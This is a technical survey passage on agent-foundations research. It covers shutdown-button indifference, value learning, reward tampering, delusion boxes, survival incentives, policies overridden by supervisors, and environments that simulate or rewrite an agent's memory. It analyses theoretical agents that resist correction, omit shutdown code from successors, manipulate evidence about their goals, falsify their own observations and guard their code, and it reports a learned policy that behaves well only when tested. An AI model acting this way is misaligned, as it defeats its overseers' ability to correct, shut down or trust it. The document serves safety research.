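Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI beside explosives, with a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection, and asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the outcome. Soares and colleagues adapt his method to the shutdown button by adding a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's first action:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

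With this correction, the expected utility of $a_1$ is $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ whether or not the programmers press the button. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when they press the button, because $f(a_1)$ is constant by then and doesn't affect the choice of the second action.

Until the button can be pressed, however, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain no one will press it. Suppose a fair coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button after tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin came up heads. Since the agent acts as if the button will not be pressed, it values building the arm at 10. It therefore builds the arm, as though shutting itself down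 after tails could prevent tails.

The second failure concerns successors. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery and can save a little time by leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the button. The agent leaves the code out because the saving raises $U_N$ in the case without a press, the only case that affects its choice. It does so however small the saving and however large the penalty in $U_S$ for machines that keep running. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure but still makes the agent take bad gambles. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but consider the problem of successors harder. They conclude that none of the proposals they examined meets all their requirements.

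An ignorant agent handles the coin better. It allows for the button being pressed but assumes that its present policy will go on acting afterward, so it counts the 0 for tails whether or not it builds the arm. Both options are worth 5, so it has no reason to build the arm. But it is no more careful about its successors, since it is indifferent between one that accepts correction and one that does not.

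### Two designs for value learning

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes switching from one utility function to another as the most basic form of value learning, in which an agent infers its goal from evidence. The two ways to build a value learner give the agent opposite motives.

In the first design, a learning rule replaces the utility function as evidence comes in, so $u_{t+1}$ depends on the history. For example, a drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at the office, and a message will say which. Delivering it to the place the utility function specifies is worth 9, and delivering it elsewhere is worth nothing.

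If the drone starts with a function that rewards delivery to the home, it expects the message to replace this function half the time. Judged by its current function, learning is worth 4.5 and ignoring the message is worth 9. A realistic drone will therefore modify itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues credit this point to Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. As with correction, the reason is that no later utility function can produce better behaviour by the standard of $u_t$ than $u_t$ itself.

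Starting with a compromise doesn't solve this. Suppose the first function gives half credit, 4.5, for delivery to either place. The drone is then indifferent to learning, and it would stop if reading the message carried even a small penalty.

The second design keeps one utility function throughout and puts the uncertainty inside it:

$$u(h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,u_i(h),$$

where $w_i(h)$ is the probability, given the history $h$, that $u_i$ is the right goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind. *value learners and wireheading*, a forum post that uses the example of the sandwich drone, explains that Dewey's agent scores each possible future with the weights it would have in that future. After the message, all the weight is on one place, and the drone delivers the sandwich there for 9. If it ignores the message, it is right only half the time.

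| Design | Value of learning | Value of not learning |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced function, starting with "home" | 4.5 | 9 |
| Replaced function, starting with half credit for each | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fixed function with uncertainty | 9 | 4.5 |

In the fixed design, the weights change, but the rule that scores every history is fully specified before the first step. This rule is modification-independent as long as the weights depend only on world actions and percepts. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies, and a realistic drone will keep its ability to learn because learning serves its current utility function.

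### Manipulating the evidence

The fixed design gives an agent a reason to learn but doesn't guarantee that it will learn honestly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines how the conflict between following present values and learning future ones can lead an agent to manipulate the learning process.

Suppose a correct delivery to the office is worth 9 and a correct delivery to the home is worth 6, because the home is farther away. The drone can ask the customer, who answers truthfully, or a receptionist, who always says "office". If the weights follow the answer, asking the customer is worth $0.5\cdot9+0.5\cdot6=7.5$ and asking the receptionist is worth 9, so the drone asks the receptionist.

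The problem disappears if the weights follow Bayes' rule with an accurate model of both people. The receptionist's answer then leaves the weights at 0.5, and the drone can expect at most 4.5. In general, Bayesian weights satisfy

$$\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,w_i(hae)=w_i(h),$$

so no action can be expected to shift the weights towards an easier goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "uninfluenceable" for a learning process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Such a process still allows an agent to speed up its learning by undesirable means, for instance by interrogating the user.

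The design also moves the risk of a mistake from the goal to the rule that sets the weights. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain what satisfies them. It would try to find out whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' protests count as evidence about the goal only if the rule is written that way.

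The agent cannot fix this rule from experience, because it never observes the right goal to check its inferences against. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore discusses an alternative in which the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. The agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, provided they would do so in the same way in the hypothetical case. But it may ignore a real correction that it predicts the user would not have made in the hypothetical case.

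### Removing exploration

An agent with a bad prior may never try the best action, so its designers may want to add exploration. In the earlier two-step example, suppose the agent gives $\nu_1$ a weight of 0.3. Always taking $b$ is then worth 1.00, and starting with $a$ is worth 0.91. If the designers make the agent start with $a$ one time in ten, the expected total is

$$0.9\cdot1.00+0.1\cdot0.91=0.991.$$

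A realistic agent that can choose its policy before the first step gains 0.009 in expectation by selecting one without forced exploration. This choice is a mistake if the true environment is $\nu_1$, where exploration would have raised the average total reward from 1.00 to 1.054, but in $\nu_2$ exploration would have lowered it to 0.964. The designers are therefore right to force exploration only if they have better reason than the agent to believe that the environment is $\nu_1$.

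The agent removes only exploration that it believes isn't worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Thompson sampling, which also tends to reduce expected utility.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares how different agents respond to correction in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

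| Agent | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses the current function and foresees its effect on later actions | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, and collects diamonds after the correction |
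| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed goal | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The third agent succeeds partly because its path leads past the user. It has no reason to make a detour for correction, whereas the fourth agent does if it knows the user is trustworthy.

These results depend on three assumptions, which the paper equates with modification-independence. The reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world, must not carry information about how the world will change, and must not score its own later versions. If the second assumption fails, the second agent may alter its reward function just to see how the user reacts. The third agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as though it will never observe later reward functions.

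The paper recommends choosing between the second and third agents based on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. It also suggests combining the third and fourth into an agent that would infer the user's goal from evidence but ignore possible changes to the inference process when planning. If its inferences went wrong, the user could replace that process without the agent resisting.

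### Learning under overridden actions

The agents discussed so far plan with a known model. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study which responses to interference emerge from training. They extend the Markov decision process with a rule $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The rule can represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, a damaged motor, or random exploration. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act.

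They compare four algorithms. Three keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action that was actually executed. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, each algorithm shifts the value towards $r$ plus the discounted value of $s'$, which they calculate differently:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action in $s'$.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's policy.
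- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually happens next, including any override.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, ignores the individual steps. It tries out whole policies and favours those with a higher total reward.

The equation that Q-learning solves doesn't include the rule $P_A$, so the solution is the optimal policy for a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution if every action keeps being executed in every state. They prove that Virtual Sarsa does too if its policy also settles on the highest-valued actions. An override that always blocks some action would break the first condition. Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't.

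In their main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and a random 10 per cent of choices lead to the opposite place. Completing the task pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function pays 1 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

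| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10 per cent of reversed choices. An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8.

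Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa keep triggering the supervisor's intervention because their tables assign the −3 reward to the action "abort" rather than to the attempt to exploit the flaw. Empirical Sarsa learns that real tasks end badly and avoids them, but it would still try to exploit the flaw if it were in one. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well only when tested. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

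An agent doesn't have to observe an override to learn a policy that avoids it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model's causal diagram to show that each decision depends on the state and not on the result of the modification. The evolution strategy can produce a deceptive policy simply because such policies receive more reward during training.

Earlier experiments had suggested that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it follows, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy but still ignores overrides. The convergence proofs cover only algorithms with a separate table entry for every state and action. They don't establish how neural networks behave, because a network's estimate for one state also affects its estimates for others.

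An agent that ignores overrides of its actions also fails to avoid harmful ones. Langlois and Everitt also trained the algorithms on simplified versions of two existing test environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite.

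Designers can get the right behaviour in both environments by deciding separately how to record each kind of interference. If Q-learning records the action the policy chose rather than the random one the drunk agent carried out, the whisky's effects become part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to avoid it. The same distinction applied to the robot with the magnet on its casing. This solution works only if the interference depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. It fails for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy, because the outcome of a real task then depends on what the agent would have done in simulation.

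## Code stored in the environment and falsified observations

To simulate an agent's policy, a supervisor needs access to the program that implements it. Everitt and colleagues rule out such a supervisor by assuming that percepts depend on world actions and not on code. Two papers from 2011 don't make this assumption. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets the environment read the agent's code. The companion paper, by Ring and Orseau, also lets the environment overwrite the code and gives the agent a device for falsifying its own observations.

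### Readable and writable code

In this setting, the agent is a program stored as data in the environment. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it, so the program can require as much computation as AIXI. At each step, the device applies the current program to the history and outputs an action $a=(\check a,c')$, where $\check a$ is an action in the world and $c'$ is the program that should run next.

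If the environment can read the code but not write it, the agent's choice of $c'$ always takes effect. With a constant discount factor, the value of an action is then

$$Q(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(h')+\gamma\,Q(h'\,c'(h'))\,\bigr],\qquad h'=hao,$$

where $c'(h')$ is the action that the next program takes after history $h'$. The initial program $c_0$ always takes the action with the highest value. This is the realistic value function again, with programs instead of policy names. The difference is that $\rho(o\mid ha)$ may now depend on $c'$ as well as on $\check a$.

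If the environment can also write the code, it returns two things, an observation $o$ and the program $c$ that will run next:

$$Q(ha)=\sum_{(o,c)}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(h')+\gamma\,Q(h'\,c(h'))\,\bigr],\qquad h'=ha(o,c).$$

The agent still proposes a program $c'$, but the proposal only affects how likely it is to receive each possible program. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and always proposes to keep its code. At each step, the environment has a 5 per cent chance of replacing the code with a program that never earns anything. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's future is worth $0.5/(1-0.9\cdot0.95)=3.4$. Without this risk it would be worth 5.

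Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if its code can change so that it no longer optimises its utility function. The machine keeps running after such a death, whereas a semimeasure's missing probability represents a future without percepts. The environment cannot alter the outside device. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) later removed this device and let the environment compute the agent.

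### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring use a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to take any action except some default one. A utility maximiser accepts if it is sure the offer is real. If it accepts a false offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

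Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step in ordinary life, and the simpleton earns 0.8 per step if the offer is real and 0 if it is not. With $\gamma=0.9$, refusing is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. If the agent believes the offer is real with probability $p$, accepting is worth $8p$, so it accepts when $p$ is above 0.625. This threshold is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.8. It does not depend on the discount factor, because both streams of reward start immediately and continue forever.

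The threshold is much higher if the agent can investigate first. Suppose it can find out for certain whether the offer is real by spending one step on ordinary work and observing. This is worth

$$0.5+0.9\,[\,8p+5(1-p)\,]=5+2.7p,$$

and accepting immediately is better only when $p$ is above 0.94. A real offer can also be a bad one if it might lapse. If there is a 10 per cent chance after every step that payment stops for good, becoming a simpleton is worth only $0.8/(1-0.9\cdot0.9)=4.2$. An agent that still had its own code could go back to earning 0.5, but the simpleton can't. The agent should accept only if the chance of lapsing is below one in fifteen per step.

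An environment like this violates modification-independence. An agent could keep its code and copy the simpleton's world actions, but the environment would read the code and withhold the reward. Two histories with the same world actions and percepts can therefore lead to different rewards, depending on which program is stored. The theorem that realistic agents make only harmless changes does not cover the gambit. A realistic agent that accepts at $p=0.7$ is acting correctly by its own standard, since it expects 5.6 instead of 5, even though it has a 30% chance of getting nothing.

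### The delusion box

In the gambit, the environment really gives the agent the reward it is offered. In Ring and Orseau's second extension, the agent can itself produce the appearance of success. They begin by noting that goals are hard to specify. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will learn to drive in circles instead of exploring. They argue that an intelligent agent in the real world will probably also find ways to change the signals it receives.

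They model this with a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent's action has two parts, $a=(d,a^e)$. The inner environment receives $a^e$ and returns an observation $o^e$. The box then applies the program $d$, and the agent sees $o=d(o^e)$. At first $d$ leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment has no access to $d$, so it cannot penalize the agent for using the box.

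*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a real example of such a shortcut. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets players run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game. An agent that plays for points could in principle use this bug to change how the game awards them.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in which future steps they count:

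| Agent | Source of utility | Steps that count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | the next $m$, equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, at most once | all, with weight halving at each step | yes, if this is faster |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of the next observation | the next $m$, equally | yes |
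| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so less probable histories are better | only the one $m$ steps ahead | not consistently |

#### The reinforcement-learning agent

This agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it yields 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most $Pr+(1-P)$, because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

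$$P>Pr+1-P,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $r=0.9$ it is 0.91. The calculation is deliberately unfavourable to using the box, since it assumes that trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, while honest behaviour in a world without a box earns the maximum. If honest behaviour earns 0.5 in both worlds, $P$ only has to exceed 0.5. If trying to use a nonexistent box loses no reward compared with honest behaviour, any positive $P$ is enough.

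Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument needs, which is not guaranteed. With a bad enough prior, AIXI could keep earning a reward of 0.5 and never try the delusion box. The argument therefore applies to a well-informed reward maximiser, which becomes less reliable as it learns more about its situation.

#### The goal-seeking agent

The goal is a condition on observations, so the box can satisfy it by producing the right ones. Let $\ell_o$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and let $\ell_a$ be the number of steps it takes to reach the goal honestly. Since weight halves at every step, the agent prefers the box at the latest when

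$$P\cdot2^{-\ell_o}>2^{-\ell_a},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>2^{\ell_o-\ell_a}.$$

Suppose a robot's goal is to see a mountain hut that is ten steps away. The box can display the hut after one step, so the robot uses it once $P$ exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002. If the hut is one step away, the box saves no time, so under this argument the robot has no reason to use it.

#### The prediction-seeking agent

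This agent does best in a predictable environment. A universal predictor makes about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose the environments that contain a delusion box have a total weight of $2^{-20}$, and the true one among them has a weight of $2^{-120}$. The agent would make about 20 errors before becoming confident that there is a box, but about 120 before learning how the world behind it works. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence and avoids about 100 errors.

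#### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible, so the same numbers give it a reason not to use the box. If the agent uses the box to determine its own observations, every environment with a box predicts them equally well, so none of them loses weight. The probability $\rho(h)$ then cannot fall below $2^{-20}$. By observing the inner environment, the agent can reduce $\rho(h)$ towards $2^{-120}$. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to act similarly.

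Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if it can't predict the environment and the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that can produce random noise would be much more attractive. If each noisy observation has four equally likely values, $\rho(h)$ shrinks to about a quarter of its previous value at every step, even though the agent learns nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau's box runs a program that the agent supplies, so it can't produce such noise unless the program has a source of randomness.

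The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to change only the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it still sees the world. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer see the world.

### How a reward maximiser becomes a survival agent

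The agents in the delusion-box argument are immortal, so they have nothing to lose by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then combine the box with writable code. They define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 whenever its present code is the same as its original code, and 0 otherwise. They argue that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like this survival agent under the following conditions:

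- The agent already knows its environment.
- Only two programs can ever run: the original and a simpleton that always takes the same action, always selects itself, and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The agent still receives everything that the inner environment sends, because this information fits into the part of the observation that is not the reward.

While the original code is running, it sets the reward to 1, since anything less would not be optimal. Once the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. Apart from a one-step delay left out of the argument, the agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its original code chose the action, so the reward measures whether that code has survived.

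The result depends largely on the second condition. If the replacement program also kept the reward at 1, the reinforcement-learning agent would lose nothing by being replaced, while the survival agent would still resist. A reward maximiser has reason to protect whatever keeps the reward high, which need not be its own code.

Even so, the box can change an agent's priorities dramatically. Suppose that an agent can either work, with a 5 per cent chance per step that something replaces its code with the simpleton, or guard its code, which removes the risk but leaves no time for work. Honest work earns 0.5 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are:

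| | Always work | Always guard |
|---|---|---|
| Without the box | 3.4 | 0 |
| With the box | 6.9 | 10 |

Guarding the code is worthwhile only with the box, which gives the agent a reward of 1 per step whatever it does in the outside world, so it can devote all its actions to staying safe. It would otherwise earn nothing while guarding the code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to the time before an agent can tamper with its reward, arguing that the possibility of doing so later gives a reward maximiser a strong reason to preserve itself and to deceive its operators, who might otherwise intervene. For example, an agent that earns 0.5 per step and expects to reach the box after ten steps values its future at 6.7 instead of 5, provided that it is still running by then. The size of this effect depends on the discount factor, since an agent that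 gives little weight to rewards ten steps away has little reason to wait for the box.

A survival agent may learn little about the world. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it can't find out whether the punishment has stopped or the action has become useful.

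The other agents also have reason to protect their code, though the results are less clear. A goal-seeking agent may look for safety before it deludes itself, for instance by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the real goal is dangerous, it may go straight to the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs to look at the world to detect threats to its code, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive to act intelligently, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it. To show this, Ring and Orseau consider a related agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever it fails to predict an observation. It must keep its code to do this, but keeping it doesn't guarantee that anything surprising will happen.

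Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. But it is designed only to learn, and people usually want machines to do something else. An agent that values only information also has no reason to spare something if it could learn more by destroying it.

Most of these results lack complete proofs, so Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. The threshold for the reinforcement-learning agent follows from its assumptions by simple algebra. The equivalence with the survival agent is much more tentative, because it covers only an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau say only that it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave the same way.

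### Utility over a learned model

All four of these agents calculate utility from their observations. Hibbard argues that this is why three of them want the box, and that people avoid the problem by judging the world through a mental model. For example, he is content believing that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see or hear them. Deluding his senses would make this model less accurate without making the dogs any happier.

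His agent first finds the single stochastic program $q$ that best explains its history, weighing how well each program fits against how long it is. This program has internal states, which represent the parts of the world the agent can't observe. Let $z$ be a possible sequence of these states. The utility of a history is then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

an average over everything that might be going on behind the observations. The agent's actions have to be part of $h$. If the agent could not take into account that it had switched on the box, it would mistake the false observations for real ones.

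Hibbard's first example has three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. The new value of $s$ is the XOR of the old values of $r$ and $v$, flipped with probability 0.01. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and gets a utility of 1 for guessing $r$ correctly. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice.

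An agent that uses its real observations always predicts the next $r$ correctly, because it equals the $s$ the agent has just seen. If the agent overwrites its observations, it has to calculate the bits from memory, and the random flips accumulate. It guesses correctly with probability 0.96 after 7 steps without real observations and 0.72 after 70 steps. In the long run it does no better than chance. Since false observations bring no utility to make up for this loss of accuracy, the agent does not falsify its observations.

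This protection relies on the agent needing fresh information. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so its utility function no longer gives it a reason to prefer real observations. Without the random flips in the example, the agent would be indifferent to the box.

The approach also requires designers to know enough about the world to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. The description then has to match something in that model. For example, the agent might have to find a person called John Smith and work out whether he is healthy. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A separate utility function has to motivate the agent while it learns the model. Hibbard supports his approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class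 of agents.

A delusion box changes the reward signal on its way to the agent, but an agent could also corrupt the source, for instance by manipulating the people who set the reward. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes a way to avoid this with agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. AIXI gets these values from a fixed equation, whereas a self-modelling agent predicts them from experience. The proposal therefore assumes that the agent's past calculations are a good guide to its future ones, which may not hold the first time the agent has an opportunity to corrupt its reward.

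### Value reinforcement learning

Describing a goal in terms of a learned model is especially hard if the model is a neural network whose internal states the designers can't interpret. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep the convenience of rewards while removing the agent's incentive to falsify them. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u^*$, which describes what its designers want.

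In their model, the agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A judge assigns the true reward $u^*(s)$, but the agent sees only $r=d_s(u^*(s))$, where $d_s$ is whatever distortion the agent's sensors have in that state. The agent has two beliefs about the reward. The first, $B(r\mid s)$, is its prediction of what it will see, distortions included. The second is

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_u C(u)\,[\,u(s)=r\,],$$

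where $C(u)$ is the initial probability that $u$ is the right utility function, and the bracket is 1 if $u(s)=r$ and 0 otherwise. This is how likely the agent would consider each reward if its sensors were honest. Once it has seen a reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent expects the state to have utility

$$\bar u(s,r)=\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r),$$

and the value $V(a)$ of an action is the average of $\bar u(s,r)$ over the states and rewards that the agent predicts under $B$.

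This does not help by itself, because the agent treats every reward as the true utility of the state. After seeing $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions with $u(s)=r$. The expected utility of the state is then $r$, so the agent maximises expected reward like any other reinforcement learning agent.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is consistency-preserving if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. For such an action,

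$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[\,u(s)=r\,]}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u),$$

so the agent can't expect the reward to shift its beliefs towards any particular utility function. The value simplifies to $V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$. The reward has disappeared from the formula, and with it the incentive to falsify the reward.

For example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that gives $-1$ for losing and probability 1/3 to one that gives $+1$ for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent can make its sensor always report 1.

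| Action | Value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Lose, with the sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | no |
| Lose, with an honest sensor | $-1/3$ | yes |
| Reach a neutral position, with an honest sensor | 0 | yes |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and gives itself false evidence that losing is good. The restriction rules this out because the false evidence always shows a reward of 1, while an accurate sensor would show 1 with probability only 1/3. The best permitted action is to avoid the loss.

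Everitt and Hutter say the restriction also permits two other distortions in this example, a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and $-1$. By their definition, though, it permits these only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 with or without the distortion. After a loss, both distortions change the reward probabilities. This doesn't affect the example's conclusion.

They also tested the idea in a small program with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four kinds of sensor. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could enter only states with accurate sensors.

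The method assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating $C$ from the agent's predictions in a few situations where the designers know the sensors are accurate. Each situation gives one equation per possible reward. Their experiment had 7 rewards and 10 utility functions, so one situation was too few, but two well-chosen ones were enough. This works only if the list of utility functions is finite and can reproduce the agent's predictions.

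The requirement of exact agreement is also fragile. If $C$ assigns a reward probability 0.333 and $B$ assigns it 0.334, the action is forbidden, so small errors in either belief could leave the agent with no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action always remains, and leave open how well approximate agreement would work. They also assume that sensors are distorted only when the agent does so deliberately, since the restriction doesn't prevent accidental distortion or interference by others. Some utility functions might directly reward having a distorted sensor, so designers also have to choose the list carefully.

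The most important limitation is that the agent acts only once. Over many steps, it would have to use what it had learned from earlier rewards without gaining a reason to manipulate later ones. Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to remain willing to learn, because it evaluates actions with the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward. They leave the many-step case to future work.

### Environments that simulate the agent

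Delusion boxes let an agent interfere with what it sees. Extended environments, which have access to the agent's program, respond to its hypothetical behaviour as well as its actual actions, so the probability of a percept has the form $\nu(e\mid ha,\pi)$. For example, a supervisor might test a policy in simulation before letting it act.

Suppose an agent sees a green light at every step and can take action $a$ or $b$. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes $a$ and its program would take $b$ under a red light, and 0 otherwise. The light is never red. An agent that would take $a$ under either light gets no reward, however long it experiments with its actions under the green light. It cannot tell from its history that the problem is how it would respond to red.

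When the policy $\pi$ is fixed, an extended environment looks like an ordinary one, because $\nu(e\mid ha,\pi)$ then depends only on the history and the action. An agent can therefore learn to predict its percepts perfectly and still plan badly. It can work out what would follow from taking a different action, but not from having a different policy.

One proposed measure of an agent's capacity for self-reflection is its weighted average performance across a large class of extended environments. The reasoning is that many of these environments' responses will seem random to an agent that can't take its own hypothetical behaviour into account, so a good score is evidence of self-reflection. But the score also depends on which environments the average includes and how it weights them.

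Extended environments also penalize some apparently harmless self-modifications. The chess agent could safely select a policy that resigns whenever a game begins with the queen's pawn, because it always opened with the king's pawn. If the environment simulates the agent's response to the queen's pawn before setting its reward, the agent loses reward for this defect even though no such game takes place.

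## Altered memory and death

An environment can change what an agent does without modifying its program and without the agent choosing the change. A policy maps histories to actions, so anything that can edit the stored history can influence the agent's next action. The environment can also stop sending percepts, and then the agent never acts again.

### A history that the environment can rewrite

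*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) keeps the agent's program fixed and puts its memory in the environment. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a complete history that replaces the stored one. The agent treats this history as its real past and acts on it. An environment that doesn't tamper with the memory only adds one entry, an action and an observation, to the end of the old history. Orseau and Ring call a stored history true if it has one entry for every step so far and no entry has ever changed, and counterfeit otherwise. They tacitly assume that each entry was correct when the environment first wrote it.

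A deterministic agent can detect some alterations to its memory by working out what it would have done at each point in the stored history and comparing this with the recorded actions. The optimal learner in the earlier two-step example starts with $a$, so a memory that starts with $b$ must be false.

But a history can pass this test and still be false. For example, an environment can repeat the following procedure:

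1. Let the agent act for ten steps and record them honestly.
2. Delete the last five entries, and change the observation in the last entry that remains.

The agent chose the action in that entry before it saw the observation, so the action fits the altered history as well as the original. After 1,000 steps, the agent has a consistent history of 500 steps that the environment has altered 100 times. The environment has also received the policy's responses to different versions of the past. A supervisor could use such resets to test a policy in several situations without reading its code.

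An agent with a reliable clock would notice that this history is too short. A clock also makes other forgeries harder. The agent responds to only one history of each length, so the environment can switch to a different history of the right length only by predicting at least one action that the agent never took.

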